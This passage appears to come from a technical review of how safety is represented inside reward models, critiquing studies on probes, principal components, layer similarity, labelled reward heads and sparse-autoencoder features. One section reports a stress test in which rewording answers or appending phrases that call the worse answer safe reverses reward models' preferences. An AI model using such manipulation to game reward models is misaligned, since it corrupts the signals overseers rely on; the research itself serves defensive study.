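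The difference of means, v, may also not be the direction that separates the groups best. Suppose the first number in the hidden state is topic plus safety, and the second is topic alone. Topic has a standard deviation of 3, and the safety part has the means and spread of the first example. The group means differ only in the first number, so v = (1, 0), and the AUROC along it is only 0.673 because variation in topic obscures the difference in safety. The direction (1, −1) subtracts the topic and restores the AUROC to 0.921. Unlike a difference of means, a trained probe can find this direction.

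The mean difference can be zero even when the groups are easy to tell apart. If texts about violence lie 3 units to one side of the safe texts and texts about fraud lie 3 units to the other, the unsafe texts have the same mean as the safe ones.

### The angle to the reward head

The cosine between the safety direction v and the reward head's weight vector w measures how closely the two line up:

cos θ = (v · w) / ‖w‖

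The cosine of the angle θ between the reward weight vector w and δ, the mean hidden state of the safe texts minus that of the unsafe texts, is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. At the last layer, the average reward of the safe texts minus that of the unsafe texts is w · δ = ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖ × cos θ. The cosine alone does not measure this reward gap, because the gap also depends on the lengths of w and δ. With ‖w‖ = 1, a cosine of 0.1 and ‖δ‖ = 30 give a gap of 3, twice the gap from a cosine of 0.3 and ‖δ‖ = 5.

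A positive cosine also doesn't show why the reward differs, since a head that merely rewards short refusals would have one too. If v and w are at right angles, positions along v can still correlate with the reward, because the hidden states may vary along both directions together.

*reward-lens* reports cosines between the reward head and six concept directions in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2: 0.340 for agreement, 0.323 for verbosity, 0.290 for helpfulness, 0.287 for formality, 0.261 for confidence and 0.245 for hedging. Safety is not among the six. All six values are much larger than the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which is typically within about 0.016 of zero. Confidence and hedging should be near opposites, but both have positive cosines with the reward head, which suggests that the directions share something besides the named concepts. Length and general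 quality are obvious candidates.

To test whether these directions affect the reward, *reward-lens* adds multiples of each one to the hidden state and records the change in score. The score changes linearly, with a slope of 1.002 for agreement and 0.711 for hedging. But each slope is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the corresponding cosine, as would happen if the addition came just before the reward head, where the slope equals ‖w‖ × cos θ by definition. The slopes therefore probably add little evidence beyond the cosines.

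*reward-lens* also compares the directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. In Skywork, the cosines between them range from 0.534 to 0.917, so the safety direction is far from orthogonal to the other three. Much of what it measures may be the general difference between better and worse answers. *reward-lens* does not measure these cosines in the language model from which Skywork was trained, so it is unclear whether reward training brought the directions closer together.

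Below the last layer, alignment with w poorly predicts what the score depends on. *reward-lens* computes how much each of the models' 64 sublayers (two per layer) contributes along w. It then swaps each sublayer's activations between the two answers in a pair and measures the change in reward. For the one safety pair tested in Skywork, the rank correlation between a sublayer's contribution and the effect of swapping it was −0.07. One pair is weak evidence, but the result is unsurprising because later layers can convert other directions into reward.

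### Principal components of preference differences

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using labels. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ, ordered by variance alone. A safety dimension along which the vectors vary little would therefore come late in the list, and one that is not at right angles to the earlier components would be split among several components.

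Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, apply PCA to the difference z = h_c − h_r between the final hidden states of chosen and rejected answers. They use about 550,000 preference pairs, including HH-RLHF, and treat each component as a separate reward head, calling the result Decomposed Reward Models. The hidden states in their main tests come from two trained reward models, Gemma-2B-RM and Llama3-8B-RM. Both models are from earlier work on regularising hidden states, so their training may have included a term besides the Bradley-Terry loss.

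Luo and colleagues argue that the weight vector learned by Bradley-Terry training should resemble a principal component, though they call the relationship approximate. The algebra does not support even that. For a small score difference x,

log σ(x) ≈ −log 2 + x/2 − x²/8

Their derivation assumes that the differences z average to zero, so averaging over pairs removes the middle term and leaves −log 2 − (wᵀΣw)/8, where wᵀΣw is the variance of the differences along w. For a head of fixed length, this expression is highest when w points in the direction of least variance. The derivation does not specify the sign of one constant. The correct sign is negative, and with it the final equation's only solution is w = 0.

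Subtracting the average also removes the part of the differences that Bradley-Terry training uses first. Suppose half the pairs differ by (1, 0) in helpfulness and safety, and the other half by (0, 1). A head along (1, 1) ranks every pair correctly. Subtracting the average difference, (0.5, 0.5), leaves variance only along (1, −1), a direction that ranks one kind of pair correctly and the other wrongly. Luo and colleagues ran PCA with scikit-learn's default settings, which subtract the average, so the support for their method has to come from its results.

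They tested the first 100 components, numbered from 0, on RewardBench and on a dataset with finer categories such as humour. The table compares the best component in each category with a single reward head that they trained on the same frozen hidden states. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Category | Trained single head | Best component | Component number |
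|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-RM | Safety | 86.8 | 88.6 | 0 |
| Llama3-8B-RM | All of RewardBench | 86.2 | 86.9 | 0 |
| Gemma-2B-RM | Safety | 75.9 | 74.5 | 0 and 8 |
| Gemma-2B-RM | All of RewardBench | 73.3 | 73.5 | 0 |
| Gemma-2B-RM | Humour and entertainment | 69.0 | 96.4 | 9 |

Component 0 does best on safety in the Llama model and ties with component 8 in the Gemma model. But it is also the best component overall in both, and in the Llama model it leads on chat and reasoning too, so it looks like a general reward direction. This would make sense in a trained reward model, because the loss separates winning and losing answers along w by different amounts for different pairs, which creates variance in that direction. A component can specialise, as component 9 does on humour, where it beats the trained head by 27 points, but no component is comparable for safety.

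The 1.8-point gain on safety in the Llama model is also too small to mean much. Luo and colleagues selected the best of 100 components on the same data they used to report its accuracy. The trained single head scores 86.8 on safety in this comparison but 89.1 in another of their tables, and that 2.3-point difference is larger than the gain.

In a second experiment, they combined 50 principal components and their negatives into one reward, using 15 labelled pairs from each category to set the weights. For safety, this scored 78.3% with the Gemma reward model and 88.5% with the Llama one. Combining 100 random directions in the same way scored 80.0% and 90.3%. Information about safety is evidently spread widely enough in these hidden states that random directions recover it as well as the principal components do. SparseRM also did well with random directions on a frozen language model.

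Luo and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-tuned language model with no reward head. The principal components scored 78.6% on safety, compared with 75.3% for random directions and 69.9% for a trained single head. Comparing these results with those for Gemma-2B-RM cannot show what reward training added, because Gemma-2-9B-it is a different size and is not the model Gemma-2B-RM was trained from.

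### Similarity of whole layers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers as wholes, for example layer 16 before and after preference training. Both networks process the same n texts. Their hidden states form two matrices, X and Y, with one row per text, and the researcher subtracts each column's average. The linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if the two arrangements of texts are identical apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if no number in one layer correlates with any number in the other. Doubling every activation has no effect on it, and neither does a rotation that would make the starting model's probe fail on the trained model.

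The drawback of CKA is that the directions with the most variance dominate it. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first represents topic and has a standard deviation of 10. Before training, the second is noise with a standard deviation of 1, and after training it is +1 for every safe text and −1 for every unsafe one. The AUROC along the second number rises from 0.5 to 1, but the CKA between the hidden states before and after training is 0.9999.

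CKA can also be low when training adds no information. Suppose the second number already marks safety before training, and training shrinks the topic number tenfold and enlarges the safety number tenfold. Both versions contain the same information, but their CKA is 0.02. CKA can therefore help find the layers that preference training changed most, but it cannot be used to tell whether the change concerned safety. It would be more useful to compute CKA separately for reward models trained on safety preferences and on shuffled ones, then test the layers where the two scores differ.

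Neither *reward-lens* nor Luo and colleagues report CKA values or Fisher ratios for their reward models. The geometric results described so far for trained reward models are cosines and principal components. Studies of margins and standardised separation have used ordinary language models, as did Haldar and colleagues for their before-and-after cluster distances.

### A language model's safety direction as a training signal

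In *LEGEND*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) use a mean-difference direction from a different network to train reward models. That network is the base version of Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, so that it follows instructions but has few safeguards. For each of about 500 harmful requests from AdvBench, they collect a harmful answer from the model and a harmless one based on a refusal template such as "I cannot answer that". They subtract the last token's hidden state for the harmful answer from that for the harmless one, average the differences over all requests, and scale the result to length 1 to get the safety direction v.

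For each pair in a preference dataset, they compute

μ = v · (h_c − h_r)

which is how much further the chosen answer lies towards the safe end. They sort the pairs by μ into ten equally large groups and give them margins m from 0.1 to 1. The reward model then trains on a modified Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

If the chosen answer leads by 1.3, as in the earlier example, a margin of 1 raises the prediction error from 0.214 to 0.426, so training on the pair widens the gap between the scores for longer. The margin is positive even when the chosen answer lies less far towards the safe end than the rejected one, so using the direction never reverses the annotator's choice.

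Feng and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, on harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF and on a second safety dataset, Safe-RLHF. In the four models covered by their main results, the margins raised accuracy by an average of 2.05 points on HH-RLHF and 2.34 on Safe-RLHF, with individual gains from 0.17 to 5.39 points. The test sets had 662 and 1,000 pairs, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.5 to 2 points. Some of the individual gains could therefore be noise, but all eight were positive. Feng and colleagues draw similar conclusions from the other three models. Margins from an ensemble of three reward models gave similar average gains of 1.89 and 2.62 points but took up to twelve times as long to compute.

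The direction itself seems to matter. When Feng and colleagues used the whole distance between the two hidden states as the margin, accuracy on Safe-RLHF fell in most cases. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped 3.99 points, to below that of the version with no margin. Distant pairs already receive larger gradients under the standard loss, so margins based on distance would add to that bias. A random direction would have been a stricter comparison, but they don't describe testing one.

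The choice of language model also matters. With a direction from Llama 2 13B, the two smallest of those four reward models did worse on Safe-RLHF than they did with no margins. Llama 2 13B's projections were more tightly bunched, and Feng and colleagues infer that it was less able to distinguish harmless answers.

Because every harmless example came from a refusal template, v may represent refusal more than harmlessness. Some of the weaker results are consistent with this. When the reward models picked the best of 32 or 64 answers to a harmful question, they sometimes favoured harmless but irrelevant answers.

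*LEGEND* is good evidence that a language model without much safety training contains a direction that helps rank answers by harm. It does not measure the hidden states of the reward models it trains. If one of those models had a strong safety dimension, the margins would be part of the explanation, because they supply information about safety beyond the annotators' choices.

### Margins across layers in chat models

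*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) tracks a prompt's position through every layer of a chat model, rather than measuring a single direction at one layer. Sim and Park studied nine instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, none of which were reward models. Sim and Park took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before any answer.

At each layer they compute three margins, all of which are positive on the safe side. The first compares the distances to the two centres:

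m(h) = ‖h − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖h − μ_safe‖

This resembles MRMBench's distances to cluster centres, but the subtraction shows which group a prompt is closer to. The second margin compares the prompt's average distance from its eight nearest unsafe neighbours with that from its eight nearest safe ones. The third is the score of a trained linear probe. Sim and Park summarise each margin's values across the layers in 13 numbers, such as the final margin and the share of layers on the unsafe side. A logistic regression on all 39 numbers then classifies the prompt.

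Over seven safety benchmarks, this method reached an average AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.941 for the best single-layer probe. Features describing where the prompts lay relative to the boundary reached 0.954 by themselves, almost the full result, while those describing movement towards the unsafe side from one layer to the next reached 0.900. A safety dimension in these models is thus better described as a difference in position that persists across layers than as something the network computes in one abrupt step.

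Sim and Park also trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of margin on the ordinary test set and on the three hardest held-out benchmarks, BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Margin | Ordinary test set | Hardest held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to centres | 0.883 | 0.837 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.942 | 0.789 |
| Trained linear boundary | 0.950 | 0.825 |
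| All three | 0.955 | 0.821 |

Projection onto the mean difference, the crudest measure, performs worst on familiar data but best on unfamiliar data. To see why, Sim and Park divided the gap between safe and unsafe averages by the spread within each group. This standardised separation fell from 2.80 on the training benchmarks to 0.85 on the hardest held-out ones for the trained boundary, but only from 1.06 to 0.95 for projections onto the mean difference. The trained boundary presumably relies on details of the training prompts that do not generalise, much as the probes in *False Sense of Security* relied on phrasing.

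This makes the mean difference more attractive than the topic example suggested. A comparison between a reward model and its starting checkpoint could use both the mean difference and the trained boundary, since a gain in the trained boundary alone might come from features specific to the training data. The method would need to be changed to take hidden states from the end of the answer, where the reward model computes its score, and to compare standardised separation instead of the raw distance margin, which doubles when the hidden states are scaled by two.

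### Reward models with labelled heads

Some developers avoid searching for a safety direction by training one. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, describe how they built ArmoRM, which has 19 reward heads with names such as helpfulness, honesty and code style. They started from a finished Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B and froze its hidden layers. They then fitted each head to ratings of single answers by linear regression, which minimises the squared error

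(wᵢ · h − ratingᵢ)²

The ratings come from eight datasets and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For the safety head, the ratings are the labels in a 30,000-item version of BeaverTails, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The safety head is therefore a linear probe trained on safety labels, so its direction does not count as latent. However, its input hidden states come from preference training without those labels.

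Another small network, the gating layer, combines the 19 scores into one reward. It uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt to compute 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. Safety can therefore count for more when the prompt is dangerous than when it is a mathematics problem. The gating layer is the only part of ArmoRM that Wang and colleagues trained on the Bradley-Terry loss. They found that most of the 19 scores correlated strongly with verbosity, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each to remove the correlation.

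Since the weights depend on the prompt, ArmoRM has no single vector w. *reward-lens* instead uses the average of the 19 head vectors, which is not the combination the model applies to any particular prompt. This may partly explain why its concept directions have cosines of at most 0.080 with ArmoRM's "head", compared with 0.340 in Skywork.

An unreviewed audit of ArmoRM, submitted to a forum whose filter automatically rejected it, reports that the head weights are nearly orthogonal and that the safety and honesty scores have a correlation of 0.86. The safety head reportedly picks the preferred answer in 52% of HH-RLHF pairs but 85% of RewardBench pairs. The audit also refers to heads for harmlessness, engagement and relevance, which are not among the 19 that Wang and colleagues list, so its "safety head" may not be the one trained on BeaverTails.

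The complete model's accuracy is firmer evidence. On RewardBench's safety pairs, ArmoRM scored 92.2%, and the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its hidden layers scored 87.8%. Both models have the same hidden layers, so the gain must come from reading them differently. The Bradley-Terry model's hidden states evidently contained information useful for ranking answers by safety that its own reward head did not fully use. Some of that information may come from the end of the prompt, which the gating layer reads directly, unlike an ordinary reward head.

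## Safety features found with sparse autoencoders

ArmoRM's safety head and the mean-difference direction both represent safety as a single quantity. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can instead look for many separate features related to harm or refusal, and they have found such features in several reward models. But they usually searched for features that differ between chosen and rejected answers, and such a search could also succeed in a network that had no preference training.

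### How the dictionary works

For a hidden state x, a TopK autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Subtracting the learned vector b centres the hidden state. The matrix W_enc has one row per feature, so multiplying by it gives every feature a raw score. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives the feature activations z. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the original space, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active features' columns, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² over many texts and uses no safety labels. Because only K features can be active at once, a column reduces the error most if it represents something that recurs across texts, such as legal language or an apology.

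This can help in cases like the earlier example, where texts about violence and fraud lay on opposite sides of the safe texts and the difference of means was zero. Suppose a dictionary for that one-dimensional space has two columns, +1 and −1, with matching encoder rows, b = 0 and K = 1. A text about violence at x = 3 gets raw scores of 3 and −3, so the first feature has an activation of 3. A text about fraud at x = −3 gives the second feature an activation of 3, so each kind of harm has its own feature. A safe text at x = 0.1 produces an activation of only 0.1.

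Real networks also seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions, by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Interpretability researchers call this superposition. A single safety direction then picks up a little of many unrelated concepts. A good dictionary would list these concepts as separate features, but someone has to decide which of the thousands of features concern safety.

### Features that change the reward

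*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024) is an early study of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, built on the language model GPT-J and trained on HH-RLHF. (In another early attempt, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues briefly tried sparse coding on rewards learned during RLHF in two much smaller Pythia models.) Riggs and Brinkmann trained autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on six layers. They then took the 2,000 HH-RLHF pairs with the largest score gaps and used gradients to estimate how much the reward would change without each feature. For each of the 300 features with the largest estimates, they set the feature to zero and reran the model.

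Ablating a feature tests whether the reward depends on it. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised the reward of one chosen answer from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected answer's reward unchanged, because the feature was not active there. Other features lowered the reward for web addresses and repeated text, and some raised it for pleasantries or for telling the user "You're right". Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its reward.

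None of these features concerns harm, but the model may still have had harm features, because the study highlights only features that seemed interesting enough to test with invented prompts. The study does show how closely a reward can follow accidental patterns in the data. A commenter on the post by Riggs and Brinkmann counted HH-RLHF pairs in which only one answer contained "https://". That answer lost 940 times and won 199 times. If only the presence of a link mattered, the formula of Pukdee and colleagues would give a link a score of log(199/940), or about −1.55.

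In most of the post's tests, removing the relevant features did not fully close the reward gap between two versions of an answer. The post also proposes that most features come from pretraining and that preference training merely reuses them, but it labels this an unsubstantiated hypothesis. Testing it would have required a comparison with GPT-J as it was before preference training.

### How *SAFER* selects 32 features

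*SAFER* applies the method to safety. The researchers trained reward models from the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2, using about 102,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. The models ranked 92.3% and 94.9% of RewardBench's safety pairs correctly. WildGuardMix does not come in pairs, so someone must have paired its answers. If they used its harm labels to do so, "chosen" nearly means "safe" in that part of the data, and any safety structure the models learned from it is less clearly latent.

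The autoencoder reads hidden states from three-quarters of the way up the reward model (layer 12 of 16 in the smaller one). It has 16,384 features, of which 64 can be active at a time. The researchers trained it first on 100 million tokens of general web text and then on the safety data. For the safety data, they used only the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, where the network tends to collect information about the whole sentence.

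They then added up each feature's activations over all chosen answers, giving hᵢ⁺, and over all rejected answers, giving hᵢ⁻. The contrastive score is

sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

where C is the average of hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ over all features. Suppose C is 200. A feature with totals of 900 and 300 scores 600/1,400, or 0.43, while a rare one with totals of 9 and 3 scores only 6/212, or 0.03. The constant thus prevents rare features from ranking high on the basis of a few activations. But the totals also grow with the number of sentences. If chosen answers were longer, a feature equally active at the end of every sentence would get a positive score for that reason alone.

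To remove such features, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate the top-ranked ones from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, based on texts in which each feature was active. As a check, human raters scored 100 randomly selected features. Their scores matched GPT-4o's for more than 80% of the features and never differed by more than 2 points. GPT-4o's ratings of the 100 features with the strongest contrast clustered near 5, while those of 100 random features were much more spread out. The researchers kept 32 features with a rating of 5, including ones for refusing to give illegal guidance, protecting personal data, insults, and cybercrime.

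*SAFER* also plots the dictionary's columns in two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. In autoencoders for several reward models, the safety features form clusters, with safe and unsafe features in separate ones. The paper suggests that safety may occupy a small subspace. But UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, and there is no plot for a model before reward training, so the plots are weak evidence of what that training changed.

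### Why feature 1472 has the wrong sign

*SAFER* describes feature 1472, one of its main examples, as capturing content that involves or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory themes. But the feature has a positive contrastive score, meaning it is more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and the paper generally associates positive scores with safe behaviour. In an example about classism, the paper attributes the model's preference for the chosen answer to strong activation of this feature. Taken literally, these descriptions imply that the reward model rewards discriminatory content.

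The feature more likely responds to harm as a subject, whether an answer promotes or objects to it. For example, a refusal to write something demeaning about poor people also mentions the demeaning theme. The rating scale cannot distinguish these cases because unsafe content and refusals both score 5.

Feature 11702, by contrast, is listed among the negative features as "harmful or unsafe content", yet both GPT-4o and the human annotators describe it as active in text about avoiding harm and showing respect. In one of its example pairs, the rejected answer refuses to give tips for a video game move on the grounds that it is unsafe. When a request is harmless, cautious language like this appears in the rejected answer, which could explain the feature's negative score.

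*SAFER* does not explain either mismatch. If this interpretation is right, a feature's sign depends on whether its subject or tone is more common in winning or losing answers, so its name is a poor guide to what the model rewards. Some of the 32 "safety features" would then be better described as features that activate on discussion of harm.

### Changing the training data

The researchers tested the features by using them to select training pairs. In one experiment, they reversed the labels of the pairs in which the features most strongly favoured the chosen answer, then trained new reward models on the altered data. They compared this with selecting pairs at random and with selecting them by the gap between the original model's rewards for the two answers. The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench with 5% of the labels reversed.

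| How they selected the pairs | 1B, safety | 1B, chat | 3B, safety | 3B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Selecting pairs by features reduced safety accuracy by about 20 points and left chat accuracy intact, while selecting by reward gap reduced both. The features therefore identify the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety more specifically than the reward gap does. When GPT-4o-mini scored the pairs instead, safety accuracy in the smaller model stayed at 91.9% and chat accuracy fell to 76.8%, so its scores were not an adequate substitute for the features.

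The selected pairs may mostly contrast a plain refusal with plain compliance, and a search for phrases such as "I cannot" might find many of the same pairs. Without a comparison to such a search, it is unclear how much of the effect required an autoencoder.

The results for removing pairs are less convincing. Removing the 4% of pairs that ranked lowest on the safety features raised safety accuracy to 94.2% in the 1B model and 96.5% in the 3B model, gains of 1.9 and 1.6 points. RewardBench has 740 safety pairs, so these gains amount to about 14 and 12 more correct pairs. *SAFER* also reports two different accuracies for the 3B model after the removal of 8% of the pairs, 95.95% in one table and 94.83% in another. This difference is more than half the size of the gains.

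Safety information appears well before the last layer. With features from layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 of the smaller model, reversing 5% of the labels reduced safety accuracy to 80.1%, 73.5%, 71.8% and 63.4%, respectively. Features from layer 8, in the middle of the network, worked almost as well as those from layer 12. By comparison, *reward-lens* found that the reward itself emerges mostly in the upper layers.

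These experiments changed the data and trained each new reward model from Llama 3.2. They did not alter the reward model in which the researchers had found the features, so they cannot show that its score depended on those features. The appendix of *SAFER* reports a small, direct test of this dependence. The researchers multiplied by 5 the activation of feature 3389, which they associate with refusing harmful activities. The average reward of the chosen answers rose by 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and by 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. In one safety pair, the chosen answer's reward rose from 4.72 to 5.94, while the rejected answer's did not change.

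The score seems to depend on this feature, but probably not much. Multiplying an activation by 5 adds four times its normal value, so if the effect is roughly linear, the feature normally contributes about a quarter of 1.04, or 0.26. The near-zero effect on chat is unsurprising, since an inactive feature stays at zero when multiplied by 5. The test covers one feature and has no random feature for comparison. It also doesn't set the feature to zero to see how much of the gap between safe and unsafe answers disappears.

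### Whether preference training created the features

The way *SAFER* selects features guarantees that they differ between chosen and rejected answers. An instruction-tuned Llama would probably already have a feature for refusals. Chosen answers in safety data contain more refusals, so that feature would get a positive score even before reward training. With 16,384 candidate features, it would be surprising if the search found nothing. SparseRM selected useful autoencoder directions in a frozen Gemma model with no reward head, so the method does not need a trained reward model.

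*What's In My Human Feedback?* uses sparse autoencoders to describe seven preference datasets in terms of a small number of interpretable features. It aims to identify what annotators' choices express, not what a reward model has learned. A feature that separates chosen from rejected answers may likewise be a property of the dataset that any network able to read the text could represent.

Training the same kind of autoencoder on the starting model would provide a test, but *SAFER* does not do this. Its "pretrained" autoencoder skips only the second stage of training, on safety data, and still reads the hidden states of a reward model, as the main autoencoder does. With 5% of labels reversed, using features from the "pretrained" version lowered safety accuracy to 73.8%, nearly as far as the 71.8% of the full method. General web text was therefore enough to learn a useful dictionary, but the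 network that processed the text had already had preference training.

Comparing two dictionaries would need a control for chance differences, because autoencoders trained on identical hidden states from different random initializations can learn somewhat different features. A feature missing from the starting model's dictionary might have been missed by chance. A researcher could train two dictionaries on each network and count a feature as new only if it appears in both of the reward model's dictionaries and in neither of the starting model's. The researcher could also run the starting model's hidden states through the reward model's dictionary and calculate each feature's AUROC in both networks.

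### A reward built from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, come closer to such a comparison, although they had a different aim. They first train a TopK autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using 50 million sequences of general web text. They then discard the layers above, keep the encoder fixed, and train a new reward head on its features together with the layers below. The loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, with 80,000 preference pairs. In the resulting model, SARM, the reward is

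r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Since nothing comes after this sum, each feature contributes exactly its weight times its activation to the reward. A feature for harmful advice, active in texts about hacking and credit card theft, has a weight of −0.00088. One for insults has a weight of −0.00083, and one for ethical considerations has a weight of +0.00071. The reward depends on these features by design, which is a stronger result than a correlation but doesn't establish whether an ordinary reward model depends on similar features.

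The signs match the names, but the example texts support the names only weakly. One text listed for the "ethical considerations" feature is the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask". The "derogatory and offensive" feature is active in a mild joke about people of several nationalities in a bar. GPT-4o wrote both descriptions from samples of text, and it could easily have labeled a feature for polite endings "ethical considerations".

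SARM's dictionary was learned before preference training, so the directions that later received negative weights for harm already existed in the language model's hidden states. This supports the view that the reward model inherited its safety features from the language model. However, preference training changed the layers below the encoder, and Zhang and colleagues identified what the features respond to only afterwards, so a direction that originally represented something else could have started to respond to harm. Running the same texts through the original lower layers would show whether this happened, but the main experiments do not include that test. The language model may also have had its own safety training.

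Zhang and colleagues then took the feature with the highest contrastive score on the safety part of one benchmark, RM-Bench, multiplied its weight by a constant and scored the answers in another, RewardBench 2. Rewards for the preferred answers to safety prompts rose, while the distribution for all other answers hardly changed. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the direction of the shift is guaranteed if the feature is active and has a positive weight. The new finding is that the feature is active in safe answers from a different dataset. It may not be specific to them, since the comparison group mixes rejected answers to safety prompts with answers on every other subject, which could hide a change in the rejected answers.

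The largest version of SARM scored 73.6% overall on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for a larger Skywork model, but it scored lower on safety, with 91.3% compared with 94.2%. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size reduced the overall score to 68.4% but the safety score only to 88.9%. An encoder pretrained on the states of all tokens, not just the last token of each sentence, scored 92.9% on safety, higher than the main version. As in SparseRM and the principal-component study by Luo and colleagues, random directions preserved most of the ability to rank answers by safety. Dictionary features make that ability easier to inspect, but the network doesn't seem to store the information only in them.

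### What survives compression

If a reward model has to discard most of the information in its hidden states, the features that remain should be those it needs to predict preferences. Miao, Zhang and colleagues built a reward model called InfoRM that uses an information bottleneck to filter out information irrelevant to human preferences. The model compresses its hidden state into a code and computes the reward from that code. Its loss penalizes the information the code retains, with a coefficient β setting the size of the penalty.

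In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla trained autoencoders on the representations immediately before and after the bottleneck in reward models trained on safety preferences. They varied β and tracked which features survived. Features they classed as spurious disappeared completely, while safety features weakened but survived. Standard reward models had a higher average score on RewardBench than the best compressed one, and Liu and Shukla describe the compressed models as specialised safety auditors with poor general judgement.

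Safety features outlast spurious ones, which suggests that the preference loss makes use of them, at least when the training data concern safety. But this compares two points in one trained network, so it cannot show whether preference training created the features. The spurious features may also not have disappeared completely, because an autoencoder represents weak or rare patterns poorly and can miss patterns that are still present in the hidden states.

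### Features that change under paraphrase

A safety feature is of limited use if rewording an answer deactivates it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines pairs of answers that a reward model ranks correctly until the wording changes. The harmlessness pairs come from the HH-RLHF test set. GPT-4o repeatedly reworded the parts of each answer to which the score was most sensitive, until the reward model reversed its preference. The researchers also appended phrases that described the worse answer as safe or the better one as possibly harmful.

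Both methods reversed the preferences of all four reward models tested, including one trained specifically for safety. The researchers searched for failures, so the results show that reversals are possible but not how often ordinary rewording would cause them. Some paraphrases also change the tone, such as one that adds "Wow" to the start of advice on managing stress without alcohol. Even so, a correct ranking on a harmlessness pair evidently does not prove that harm alone decided it.

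The researchers then trained classifiers on layer 12 to distinguish the original pairs from the reversed ones. For the paraphrased harmlessness pairs, classifiers given hidden states averaged over each answer's tokens had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.59, close to chance. Classifiers given averaged autoencoder features reached at least 0.98 in all four models. They concluded that the difference is almost undetectable in the raw hidden states.

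That conclusion needs qualifying, because the autoencoder computes its features from those same states and cannot add information to them. Averaging raw states over a whole answer can cancel a pattern that appears at only a few tokens. The autoencoder identifies the active features at each token before the averaging, so a brief but strong activation survives. The gap therefore reflects how the researchers summarised the hidden states as well as the quality of the dictionary. In the paraphrase test, every reversed pair had also gone through GPT-4o and no original pair had, so a classifier could succeed by recognising GPT-4o's style, even if that style did not cause the reversal.

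### Limits of the dictionary

A reward model has no well-defined number of safety features, because the count depends on the size of the dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey point out that optimising only for accurate reconstruction and sparsity favours extremely wide dictionaries with very few active features. They propose choosing explanations that are both accurate and concise. In a wide dictionary, a concept such as refusal may split into narrower features, such as refusals of medical questions or refusals that begin with an apology. Riggs and Brinkmann found a similar split with repeated text. One feature responded to the repetition and another to the punctuation after it, and removing the first left part of the effect in place. Ablating one safety feature could similarly miss most of a model's dependence on safety.

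Sparse autoencoders may not suit the later layers of a reward model. Those that Riggs and Brinkmann trained on later layers reconstructed the hidden states less well and had features that were harder to interpret. Riggs and Brinkmann suggest that the hidden states in these layers may not be sums of a few features. If so, the method works worst close to the reward head, where the network has mostly combined safety with everything else.

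Reconstruction error can also distort interventions. One repair method in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* suppresses the features that paraphrasing or appended phrases overactivate. It then replaces the original hidden state passed to the next layer with x̂, the reconstruction from the changed features. For paraphrased harmlessness pairs, this restored the correct preference in 29.5% of cases in the Llama-based Skywork model and 44.0% in the Qwen-based one. But it also reduced general accuracy, shown in the table as per cent correct on RewardBench 2. The last four columns differ in the dataset and type of change used to select the suppressed features.

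| Reward model | Unmodified | Harmlessness, paraphrase | Harmlessness, added phrases | Truthfulness, paraphrase | Truthfulness, added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 83.0 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 59.8 | 58.3 |

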